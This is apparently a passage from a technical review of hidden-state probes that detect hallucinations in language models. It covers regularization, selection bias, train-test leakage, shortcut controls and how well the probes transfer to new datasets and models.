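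The line between the averages also ignores noise. A feature may differ between right and wrong answers but vary even more among the right ones. Fisher's discriminant, which Guo and colleagues used to weigh layers, corrects for this by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. With 4,096 features, Σ has 8.4 million separate entries, and Lee and colleagues had only about 3,300 to 16,000 training examples per dataset. Shrinkage discriminant analysis makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards a simpler matrix:

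$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\, s I$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the raw estimate, $s$ is the average variance of a feature, and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the method reduces to the line between the averages.

| Linear method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Line between the class averages | 0.834 |
| The same line plus four more directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
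| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The difference of nearly 12 points between the first and last rows comes entirely from how the probe weighs one hidden state. Shrinkage closes about 73% of that gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal seems complex mostly because covariances are hard to estimate, and that complex detectors often fit estimation noise.

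The figure for regression without a penalty is uncertain, because an appendix gives 0.950 for what seems to be the same probe. The strong penalty also added about 3 points on HaluEval-Dialogue, which has 16,000 training examples, but only about 2 on TruthfulQA, which has 3,300. If a shortage of examples were the only problem, the penalty should have helped more on TruthfulQA.

A cleaner comparison in the same work uses instruction-tuned models and changes only the strength of the penalty. Making the penalty 1,000 times stronger raised the score of a baseline probe from 0.889 to 0.921 on the last layer, and from 0.935 to 0.957 on the oracle layer. LayerMix, which uses the stronger penalty, scored 0.960. It leads the oracle layer by 0.3 points when the penalties match, but would have led by 2.5 points if the oracle-layer probe had used the weaker penalty. The last-layer probe's 3.2-point gain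 is also larger than ACT-ViT's average lead over a single position.

A wider input may need a different penalty. Lee and colleagues kept the same penalty for the three-layer concatenation, which may be one reason it scored only 0.870.

A probe can overfit even when it is trained on several times more responses than it has features. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model read a source text, a question and another model's response. They averaged the observer's hidden states over the response at one middle layer, then trained a logistic regression on these averages for 15,090 annotated responses. The four observers have between 2,048 and 5,120 features. With weak regularization, AUROC was as high as 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test data.

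Rathmayr and colleagues then reduced the features to 512 principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The test scores rose to between 0.879 and 0.894. But the scores were slightly higher, between 0.886 and 0.900, when they kept all the features and used the training data to choose a suitable penalty, so the compression had helped only because it limited overfitting.

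Many aggregated probes, including CLAP, ACT-ViT and LOTUS, compress their input. If the single-layer baseline has neither compression nor a well-chosen regularization penalty, a gain from compression can look like a gain from the extra layers.

### The best of many probes

Choosing one layer and token is also a kind of fitting, because the researcher searches through many candidates and some of them score well by luck. The size of the luck depends on the number of validation answers. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, with $m$ wrong and $n$ right answers, is

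$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers has a standard error of about 0.02. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally good probes whose chance errors are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured AUROC will exceed that probe's true AUROC by an average of 1.87 × 0.02, or about 0.04.

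Neighbouring layers are not independent, which reduces the expected bias. If the chance errors of the 20 probes have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so it is only about 0.012 when ρ = 0.9.

Measured biases are about this size or smaller. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), picking the best of 12 layers on the test data overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their test data, including some that combined the probe with another detector. To estimate the resulting bias, they picked the best of 84 such combinations on a random half of the data and scored it on the other half. Over 400 repetitions, the winner's AUROC was on average 0.002 lower on the second half.

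A bias of this size can still matter when the gains are small. When Lee and colleagues repeated their tests under a stricter procedure, the estimates changed by up to 0.010. They call this change negligible, and it is for a score near 0.95, but it is five times LayerMix's lead over the oracle layer. LayerMix may still be ahead under the stricter procedure, since the change could affect both probes equally.

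Choosing a probe on the test data inflates its test score, which biases the comparison in that probe's favor. An oracle layer is chosen this way by definition, so comparing it with an aggregated probe makes aggregation look slightly worse than it is. Choosing the layer on validation data removes this bias from the test score, but the researchers may then miss the best layer, which lowers the single-position probe's actual performance.

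Small test sets can make comparisons between detectors unreliable even without any search. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on 200 trivia questions with each of two small models. The models answered so few questions correctly that each AUROC relied on only 5 to 12 right answers. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and the researchers could not distinguish the best detector from the runners-up on either model.

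Comparing two probes on the same answers is more precise, because many chance errors affect both. If their errors have correlation ρ and each probe has standard error SE, the standard error of the difference is $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With 250 answers of each kind and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.009, so the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.017 either way. A test of that size can't establish a gain of one point (0.01), but one with 1,000 answers of each kind just about could.

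### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation gives an honest score for the whole procedure, including the search. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task from the last token of the prompt. With 444 tasks, 2,560 features and eight candidate layers, it worked as follows:

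1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other tasks into five parts. For each combination of eight layers and five penalty strengths, train on four parts and score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test part.
3. Take the combination with the best average score and retrain it on all the tasks outside the outer test set.
4. Score the outer test set once.
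5. Repeat all of this for 50 random outer test sets and average the scores.

The probe's AUROC was 0.881. The search picked layer 30 most often, but only 16 times out of 50, and it picked each of the eight layers at least twice. This instability did little harm, since the eight layers' cross-validated scores in a separate sweep ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878.

Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 measures only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. By the formula above, the uncertainty from having so few tasks is closer to ±0.03. More splits would narrow the published interval without making the result more certain.

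Averaging layers can limit the harm from choosing a poor layer. If the validation data favour a poor layer, a single-layer probe depends on it entirely, while an average of five layers gives it a weight of one fifth. An equal-weight average of all the layers requires no choice of layer. This is a real advantage when validation data are scarce, but researchers lose it if they try many versions of the average and report the best. Versions can differ in the number of layers, the pooling rule, the size of the network and the position of a window of layers such as the one LOTUS uses.

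A detector that learns how to combine layers should also learn the combination from answers that the layers' probes were not trained on. Suppose instead that each probe scores its own training answers, and a second classifier learns from those scores how much weight to give each layer. The layer whose probe memorised the most will look the most reliable and get too much weight.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) avoids this problem when combining probes from nearly every layer to detect environmental and social themes in text. Within each training set, the researchers score every text with probes that weren't trained on it, and they train the combining classifier only on those scores. They then retrain the layer probes on the full training set before scoring the test texts.

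### Answers to one question on both sides of the split

Many studies sample several answers per question. If the researchers split the data by answer, some answers to a question usually end up in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose that each of ten answers has a 75% chance of going to training. The question then appears on both sides unless all ten answers go the same way, which gives a probability of

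$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

Sharma and colleagues found an overlap of 92.6% to 95.7% among questions the model answered correctly at least once. A probe can exploit this overlap by learning which questions tend to get wrong answers. If several sampled answers are almost identical, it may also match a test answer to a near-copy in the training set.

To measure the effect, they trained the same detectors on the same answers under both kinds of split. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, multiplied by 100. Each cell lists the question-level result first, then the answer-level result.

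| Dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67.7 → 81.0 | 79.1 → 82.9 | 79.3 → 91.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 77.5 → 85.2 | 85.4 → 87.6 | 87.8 → 94.0 |
| TriviaQA | 88.8 → 92.5 | 92.8 → 93.6 | 91.7 → 94.1 |
| TyDiQA | 79.9 → 91.8 | 82.8 → 86.8 | 87.9 → 94.7 |

The answer-level split raises every score, but by different amounts. Over all eight combinations of model and dataset, it adds an average of 3.0 points for ACT-ViT, 6.4 for LOTUS and 8.0 for HARP. It therefore distorts comparisons even when all the detectors use the same split.

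On TriviaQA with Qwen, ACT-ViT leads LOTUS under the question-level split but trails it under the answer-level split. Leakage in the answer-level split can also hide a gain from aggregation. ACT-ViT's average lead over HARP, which uses only the last layer, is 6.0 points under the question-level split and 1.0 point under the answer-level split.

Sharma and colleagues don't test why LOTUS benefits more than ACT-ViT. It may be because LOTUS's random forest can isolate small groups of similar training answers, and so is better at matching an answer with its near-copies.

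A score such as EigenScore, which is the same for all ten answers, doesn't benefit from the overlap because it needs no training. An answer-level split therefore also exaggerates the advantage of trained probes over label-free scores.

With paired examples, the overlap could help or hurt, because the training answer most similar to a test answer may have the opposite label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* keeps both members of each pair in the same fold when choosing a layer. Lee and colleagues describe balancing the labels between folds but do not mention grouping the answers by question.

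Splitting by question may still leave some leakage if many questions concern the same people or places. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found that models' answers can depend heavily on associations between a person and a single phrase in the question. For example, a mention of Warner Bros. Records may have led a model to choose Eric Clapton even though another clue ruled him out. A probe trained on other questions about Clapton might learn that his name often goes with errors. Putting all questions about one person on the same side of the train-test split would prevent this.

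### What within-question AUROC reveals

A question-level split prevents a probe from memorising particular questions, but a probe can still earn a high AUROC by recognising difficult types of question. Within-question AUROC removes this advantage. For question $i$, let $H_i$ be the set of wrong answers, $C_i$ the set of right ones and $s_{i,k}$ the score of answer $k$. Sharma and colleagues define

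$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{WQ}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{k \in H_i} \sum_{k' \in C_i} \left[\mathbb{1}(s_{i,k} > s_{i,k'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_{i,k} = s_{i,k'})\right]}{\sum_i |H_i|\,|C_i|}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sums include only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. A question with five of each contributes 25 pairs, and one with nine wrong answers and one right answer contributes nine.

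With Qwen on TruthfulQA, HARP's ordinary AUROC was 77.5 but its within-question AUROC was only 67.8, so a large part of its performance came from telling questions apart. The drop was smaller for LOTUS (87.8 to 82.1) and ACT-ViT (85.4 to 78.5). On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the two scores differed by at most 3 points for every detector, and HARP's within-question score with Qwen was higher than its ordinary score.

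This supports the idea that LOTUS and ACT-ViT detect something about the individual answer that HARP misses. But HARP differs from them in other ways besides the number of layers, so the extra layers may not be the reason.

The measure is noisier than ordinary AUROC. Each test had about 900 to 2,100 pairs, but they came from far fewer questions, at most about 76 for Qwen on TyDiQA. The standard deviation over five random splits was usually 2 to 4 points, as large as most of the differences between LOTUS and ACT-ViT.

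Within-question AUROC also excludes questions that the model always gets wrong, so a high score doesn't show whether a detector catches repeated errors, which are often the ones a user most needs to catch. A detector that flags hard questions is useful too, so reporting both measures makes sense.

The same problem arises when a test mixes answers from several models, because a probe can raise its score by recognising a model's style. In the data of Rathmayr and colleagues, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained unsupported claims, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on all the responses together but averaged 0.857 when they tested it on each of the six models' responses separately.

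### When labelled answers are scarce

A probe that learns fewer weights may do better when there are few labelled answers, even if it discards useful information. Lee and colleagues compared full logistic regression with partial least squares, which finds a small number of directions along which the hidden states vary together with the labels. The first of these directions is the mean shift. Partial least squares with three directions did better than full logistic regression when there were at most 200 training examples, but worse when there were 500 or more.

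This result concerns one layer, but the problem should be worse for an aggregated probe with more weights. To avoid it, LOTUS compresses layers and features separately, without labels. Sharma and colleagues compared this Tucker compression with PCA on different shares of the training questions. The table shows Tucker's lead over PCA in AUROC points.

| Training questions used | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA | Mean |
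|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.0 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| 10% | −0.6 | +5.1 | +2.7 | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| 25% | +1.9 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | +0.7 | +1.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| 100% | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Tucker has the clearest advantage with Llama on TruthfulQA. Elsewhere the results are mixed, and some of the differences are probably noise. For example, Tucker's score with Llama on TruthfulQA fell from 81.6 to 79.5 when the training data doubled from 5% to 10%.

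The comparison also puts PCA at an avoidable disadvantage. PCA can't produce more components than it has training answers, so it produced fewer features than LOTUS's 896 in all the tests with 5% of the questions and in both TyDiQA tests with 10%. LOTUS's three largest leads over PCA, 5.1, 4.0 and 3.8 points, all come from these tests. Neither method needs labels, so a user with few labelled answers could fit the compression on thousands of unlabelled ones and avoid this limit.

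If errors are rare, it also helps to keep all the correct answers instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples (spam emails in one test, dishonest answers in another). Using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty), instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

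The main tests used no held-out validation data, because someone with so few positive examples couldn't spare any. A sweep over layers would be unreliable under these conditions, so the middle layer or a plain average of several layers is probably safer.

### Random labels, length and wording

A random-label control checks whether the testing procedure itself produces a score above chance. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat all the training and selection, and test the resulting detector. The AUROC should be about 0.5, and Lee and colleagues got 0.500 ± 0.003. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also replaced the features with random numbers while keeping the real labels, and got AUROCs up to 0.06 away from chance. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on those data would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise.

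The usual label shuffle doesn't reveal leakage between answers to the same question. After shuffling, two nearly identical answers have unrelated labels, so memorising one no longer helps predict the other's label, and the AUROC returns to 0.5 even though the split is faulty. A better control is to move each question's whole set of labels to another question with the same number of answers. Answers to the same question then still tend to share a label, so a leaky split can produce an AUROC above 0.5.

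Length is the simplest shortcut to check. In Di Cicco's data, the number of tokens in the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.657 whether the code would pass. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from every feature lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal did not come from length. This correction can remove real signal, because longer tasks may be harder, and it can leave in any non-linear effect of length on the features.

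Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses only with others of similar length. Their probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, although length alone scored 0.664.

Checking whether answer length explains the gain is especially important for probes that read every token. ACT-ViT pads short answers with zeros, so the amount of padding encodes the answer's length. The maximum of each feature across tokens also tends to rise as an answer gets longer. If an aggregated probe beats a single-position one on data where length predicts errors, some of the gain may come from better access to the length.

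Differences in wording between right and wrong answers can produce a much larger false gain. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested two probes of Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval, which supplies both the right and wrong answers. The probe that concatenated upper layers and averaged over all tokens scored 0.95, while the probe that used one layer and the last token scored 0.54. A control that only compares the words of the wrong answer with those of the reference answer scored 0.98, so wording alone could explain the 41-point gap.

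The two probes scored 0.74 and 0.75 on TruthfulQA, where the same control scored 0.69. The concatenated probe's large lead on HaluEval probably comes from how the wrong answers are written. A related four-layer detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote the HaluEval answers itself, which supports this explanation.

The control uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have, so comparing it with detectors isn't fair. A high score only means that the label can be predicted from the wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as model-written and describe the control as near chance on such data, but it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their results table. Their HaluBench scores may therefore also depend partly on wording.

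### A fair test

The following protocol compares an aggregated probe with a single-position one without the problems above:

1. Use answers that the model wrote itself, and keep all the answers to one question on the same side of every split. If the same people or places recur, group the questions by those too.
2. Change one thing at a time. To test whether extra layers help, both probes should read the same tokens, and to test whether extra tokens help, they should read the same layers.
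3. Choose the single probe's layer and token by nested cross-validation, and choose the aggregated probe's settings in the same way, with a similar number of attempts.
4. Tune the penalty separately for each probe, and offer the single-position probe the same compression and the same types of classifier.
5. Train any learned combination of layers only on scores from probes that had not seen the answers in question.
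6. Report ordinary and within-question AUROC, with a confidence interval for the difference between the two probes. To compute the interval, resample whole questions instead of individual answers.
7. Run the random-label control with each question's labels kept together, and test how well length alone and wording alone predict the labels.
8. Decide in advance how large a gain would justify the more complicated probe. Rathmayr and colleagues set this margin at 0.015 AUROC before comparing their compressed probe with a carefully tuned full-width one. The tuned probe won by at most 0.010, so they kept the compressed version, which needs no tuning.

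## Do combined probes still work on new datasets and new models?

Combined probes usually lose accuracy on a new dataset, and combining layers reduces the loss only slightly, if at all. Probes that use attention across layers transfer about 1% better on average than probes on one layer chosen with validation data, when both are trained on a single dataset. Moving a combined probe to a new language model has worked better, losing 2 to 6 AUROC points in one test, but it requires extra data from the new model. The hardest transfer seems to be from answers supplied by a dataset to answers the model wrote itself. In the most direct test of this, which used only one layer, the detector did no better than guessing.

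A probe can handle one of these changes and fail at another, so the evidence for each has to be kept apart.

### A new dataset with the same model

Suresh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of layers. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of questions built from Wikidata, which ask for a city's country, a player's date of birth or a film's cast. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives twenty pairs. For each pair, they compared CLAP, which applies attention across all layers, with logistic regressions trained on each layer separately. They had four ways of using the separate probes:

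- read the last layer
- read the layer that scored best on validation data from the training dataset
- read, for each answer, the layer whose probe is most confident
- let the probes on all layers vote

The table shows how much higher CLAP's AUROC was than each alternative's, as a percentage of the alternative's AUROC. A 3.6% gain on an AUROC of 0.60, for example, would raise it to about 0.62.

| Model | Last layer | Best validation layer | Most confident layer | Vote of all layers |
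|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | +4.9% | +2.1% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | +0.9% | +1.4% | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | +5.1% | +1.3% | −1.8% | +5.2% |
| Gemma-2B | +6.3% | +3.6% | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | +5.9% |

On average, CLAP beats the validation layer by 1.4% and the most confident layer by 0.7%. Voting also uses every layer, but it was about as good as the validation layer on two models and worse on the other three, by a wide margin on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Voting may do worse partly because it discards how confident each probe is, but its results show that having every layer available isn't enough to make a detector transfer well.

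Relative gains also don't show how well the detectors work. Suresh and colleagues report poor scores for Llama-7B on the city-country questions. The version of CLAP with two encoder layers scored 57.4 after training on TriviaQA and 55.8 after training on Natural Questions. Concatenating the layers gave 56.7 to 57.5 and 53.2 to 54.4, respectively, depending on how much the probe compressed them. The paper describes CLAP's gain over concatenation as significant, but the standard deviations between runs reach 2.6 points, and the version of CLAP with one encoder layer did worse than every concatenation probe. I would not choose between detectors based on scores this close to 50.

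A test on Gemma-2B looks better for CLAP. After training on TriviaQA, CLAP scored 79.0 on the city-country questions. The best single-layer probe that pools 20 tokens with attention scored 72.3, and an ensemble of such probes from all layers scored 66.4. On TriviaQA, all three scored within 1.4 points of one another. The ensemble uses the most hidden states of the three but transferred worst. Its weights depend on which layers were reliable on TriviaQA, and that ranking may not hold on other datasets. CLAP uses only one token, so its lead could come from using more layers or from ignoring the other tokens. The scores also vary by about 4 points between runs.

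ACT-ViT, which takes the whole layer-by-token grid as input, has more encouraging results. For each of 15 pairs of model and dataset, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on the other 14 and tested it on that pair without further training. It beat the best score based on output probabilities on 13 of the 15 pairs. The margin was 37 points for Mistral-7B on film reviews.

This test is easier than it sounds because only one model-dataset pair is missing from the training data. When Mistral's answers to TriviaQA are held out, Llama's and Qwen's answers to TriviaQA remain. HotpotQA also appears in two versions, so when one is held out, the other is still in the training data. A stricter test would remove a dataset for all three models.

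The baseline, the best probability score, is also weak. For Mistral on film reviews, it is only 57, while a single-position probe trained on that dataset reaches 97.6. For Qwen, a later table in the same paper lists this score as 50 on all five datasets, but the main results list it as 67 to 75. If the zero-shot comparison used the same placeholder value of 50, its five Qwen results are less impressive than they look.

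Bar-Shalom and colleagues leave out single-position probes because they consider these probes incapable of zero-shot transfer. Such probes can't transfer between models with different features, but one trained on Mistral's answers to four datasets can score its answers to the fifth. The CLAP experiments do much the same with one training dataset. Without this baseline, the result shows that ACT-ViT transfers, but not whether it transfers better than a simple probe.

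Dubanowska and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). Sharma and colleagues cite that paper among reports that detectors rely on shortcuts tied to particular questions or datasets. According to Lee and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues also found no zero-shot transfer across datasets, but one paper, *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), reported successful transfer on free-form answers.

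### How far the error direction moves

Lee and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the failures. They compared the mean shift between right and wrong answers across their three paired datasets. The absolute cosine similarity between these shifts averaged 0.12 over three models and never exceeded 0.154. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity of about 0.013, so the shifts are only weakly related.

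A rough calculation shows what this means for a detector. Along its own dataset's mean shift, a detector scored 0.834, which under the bell-curve formula used earlier for averaging layers corresponds to $r/\sqrt{2} = 0.97$. If the hidden states vary equally in every direction, using a direction with cosine $c$ to the right one shrinks the separation by that factor:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(0.97\,c)$$

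With $c = 0.12$, the AUROC is 0.55. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so this value is only a guide, but it is consistent with the near-chance scores in the CLAP ablation.

The directions could differ because the datasets contain different kinds of error, or because each dataset has its own format and style. To test this, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The mean shifts of the halves had a cosine of about 0.85, seven times the cosine between datasets. Lee and colleagues take this as support for the first explanation. But the halves also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers, so we would expect a high cosine under either explanation. A better test would collect one kind of error in several formats.

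Some labelled data from the new dataset helps, but not enough to match probes trained fully on that dataset. Lee and colleagues adapted single-layer probes for Mistral-7B with 500 examples from the target dataset. The adapted probes averaged 0.703 over six transfers, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target. They therefore had less than half of the fully trained probes' advantage over guessing, although Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery. Their table also has no probe trained on the 500 target examples alone, so training on the old dataset may not have helped, and may even have hurt.

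### A new model with some labelled answers

In ACT-ViT, only the adapter, the matrix that shrinks the hidden states, is specific to one language model, so a user can keep the rest of the detector when switching to another language model.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two models, froze its transformer, and trained only a new adapter on labelled answers from a third model. They repeated this for each model and dataset. The adapted detector beat the best earlier baseline, usually a single-position probe, in 13 of 15 cases. It led by 2.1 points on average, and individual results ranged from 1.3 points behind to 6.7 points ahead.

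Most of that lead seems to come from ACT-ViT's architecture and the target labels. ACT-ViT trained entirely from scratch on the same target dataset scores only 0.3 points lower on average than the version with the frozen transformer, and it scores higher in 6 of the 15 cases. The adapter is also large and can have 128 times as many weights as a linear probe.

Using the whole grid was not enough here to outperform the single-position probe. The flattened perceptron takes the same pooled grid as ACT-ViT, but after the same kind of adaptation it beat the single-position probe in only one of the 15 cases and scored 3.4 points lower on average.

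Earlier training appears more useful when labels are scarce. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took an ACT-ViT trained on every model-dataset pair except Mistral on HotpotQA, and retrained only its adapter on part of that dataset. With about 1,000 labelled answers, it outperformed a single-position probe trained on all 10,000. Its lead over a probe trained on equally few labels grew as the training set shrank. The comparison doesn't include an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on 1,000 answers, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the earlier training and how much from the architecture.

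### A new model without labelled answers

LOTUS can move to a new model without labels from it. Its 896 features don't correspond between Qwen and Llama, so Sharma and colleagues align them as follows:

1. The new model, called the target, answers the training questions, and LOTUS computes the target's features for each answer.
2. The old model, called the source, reads the same questions and answers, and LOTUS computes the source's features for them.
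3. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, fits a map from the target's features to the source's: $\phi_{\text{source}} \approx W\phi_{\text{target}} + b$. This step uses no right-or-wrong labels.
4. For a new answer, the map converts the target's features, and the source's existing classifier scores the result.

The table compares this with LOTUS trained on the target's own labels. It shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

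| Transfer | Dataset | Trained on target | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 89.2 | 87.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA | 82.5 | 77.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 87.8 | 82.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA | 87.8 | 81.8 | 44.4 |

Transferring the detector with the linear map lowers its score by 1.8 to 6.0 points. Within-question AUROC falls by only 2.1 to 3.9 points, so the detector still distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. A linear map recovers most of the information the classifier uses, which suggests that the two models represent it in similar ways.

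The method saves less labelling work than it seems to. The source and target models answer questions from the same dataset, and the labels come from an automatic comparison with reference answers, so anyone who has those references can label the target's answers too. The method would save more work if people had labelled the source's answers by hand. It also has no single-layer version, so the results don't show whether reading nine layers made the transfer easier.

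Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all, because their angle features refer to the same reference examples, called anchors, in every model. Their main version first joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$, and then computes one angle per anchor $a_j$:

$$R_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_j)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_j)\|}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers in the same order, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another without changes. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and they need no labels. Joining the layers this way makes the cosine in the formula a weighted sum of the layers' own cosines, in which layers with longer vectors count for more.

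Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions just before the model answered. Moving the probes to another model lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on MMLU and SciQ, two tests of academic knowledge. On TruthfulQA with two options, AUROC fell from 89.1 to 72.5, leaving only 58% of the original margin above guessing.

When a model answers most questions correctly, the correct option is usually the one it is about to choose, and probes can predict that choice almost perfectly. A probe can therefore score well at predicting the correct option without being able to detect errors, so scores on easy questions are probably higher than an error detector's would be. TruthfulQA is more informative because it targets misconceptions, and transfer was much weaker there.

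Bakker and Louizos state that transfer doesn't need several layers, because anchors also work at a single layer. Joining the layers is convenient when the models have different depths, since it removes the need to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, but it isn't evidence of a more general error signal.

### From supplied answers to the model's own

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a direction learned from supplied answers works on answers that the model writes. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 447 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly. The mean shift from the paired examples scored 0.477 on all 817 answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing given a standard error of about 0.02. This shift was nearly perpendicular to the one computed from the model's own answers (cosine −0.095).

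The paper compares the 0.477 with an AUROC of 0.943 on the paired examples, which exaggerates the fall because the 0.943 comes from a full probe on the best layer and the 0.477 from the mean shift alone. On paired TruthfulQA examples, the mean shift scored about 0.815 for the base version of this model. Even compared with 0.815, 0.477 is a large drop, but a regularised probe might have kept more of the signal.

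LOTUS's results on the same model and dataset show that the model's own answers contain a usable signal, but the detector learned the wrong direction from the supplied answers.

Transfer between answer sources doesn't always fail this badly. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, trained on supplied statements, did clearly better than guessing on statements generated by OPT. The generated statements resembled the training ones in form, which may have helped. None of these studies repeated the test with a combined probe. LayerMix would help only if some of its layers contained a direction that works on both sources.

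Until someone shows otherwise, a user should train a probe on answers from the model it will monitor, even if a paired dataset is larger and gives a higher test score.

### Extra layers or more varied training data?

The benefit of combining layers depends on the method when the training data is held fixed. CLAP did slightly better than a single layer chosen on validation data, voting did not, and the ensemble of pooled probes did worse than its best member. ACT-ViT and the flattened perceptron used the same grid and the same 14 training pairs, yet ACT-ViT always transferred better to the held-out pair. Access to more hidden states therefore can't be the main cause of good transfer.

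Varied training data is a more plausible cause. Suppose that $k$ datasets have mean shifts with a cosine of $c$ between every pair, and that a probe learns their average direction. Its cosine with the mean shift of a new dataset is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,c}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $c = 0.12$, this cosine rises from 0.12 for one training dataset to 0.21 for four, and it cannot exceed 0.35 however many are added. Under the same assumptions as before, the AUROC on the new dataset would rise from 0.55 to 0.58, with a ceiling of 0.63. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because Lee and colleagues report only absolute cosines and some pairs may point in opposite directions. It suggests that training on more varied datasets helps a linear probe, but that adding a few won't make the probe work on new datasets in general. Lee and colleagues propose keeping the directions from several reference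 datasets instead of averaging them, but they do not test this.

The experiments don't establish how much variety helps in practice. Joint training had mixed effects on ACT-ViT, but those tests used datasets it had trained on, so they don't measure transfer to new datasets.

Separating the two causes would require training a single-position probe and a combined probe, each once on one dataset and once on several, then testing all four resulting probes on a dataset left out of training for every model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues already have suitable data, with answers from three models on each of five datasets.
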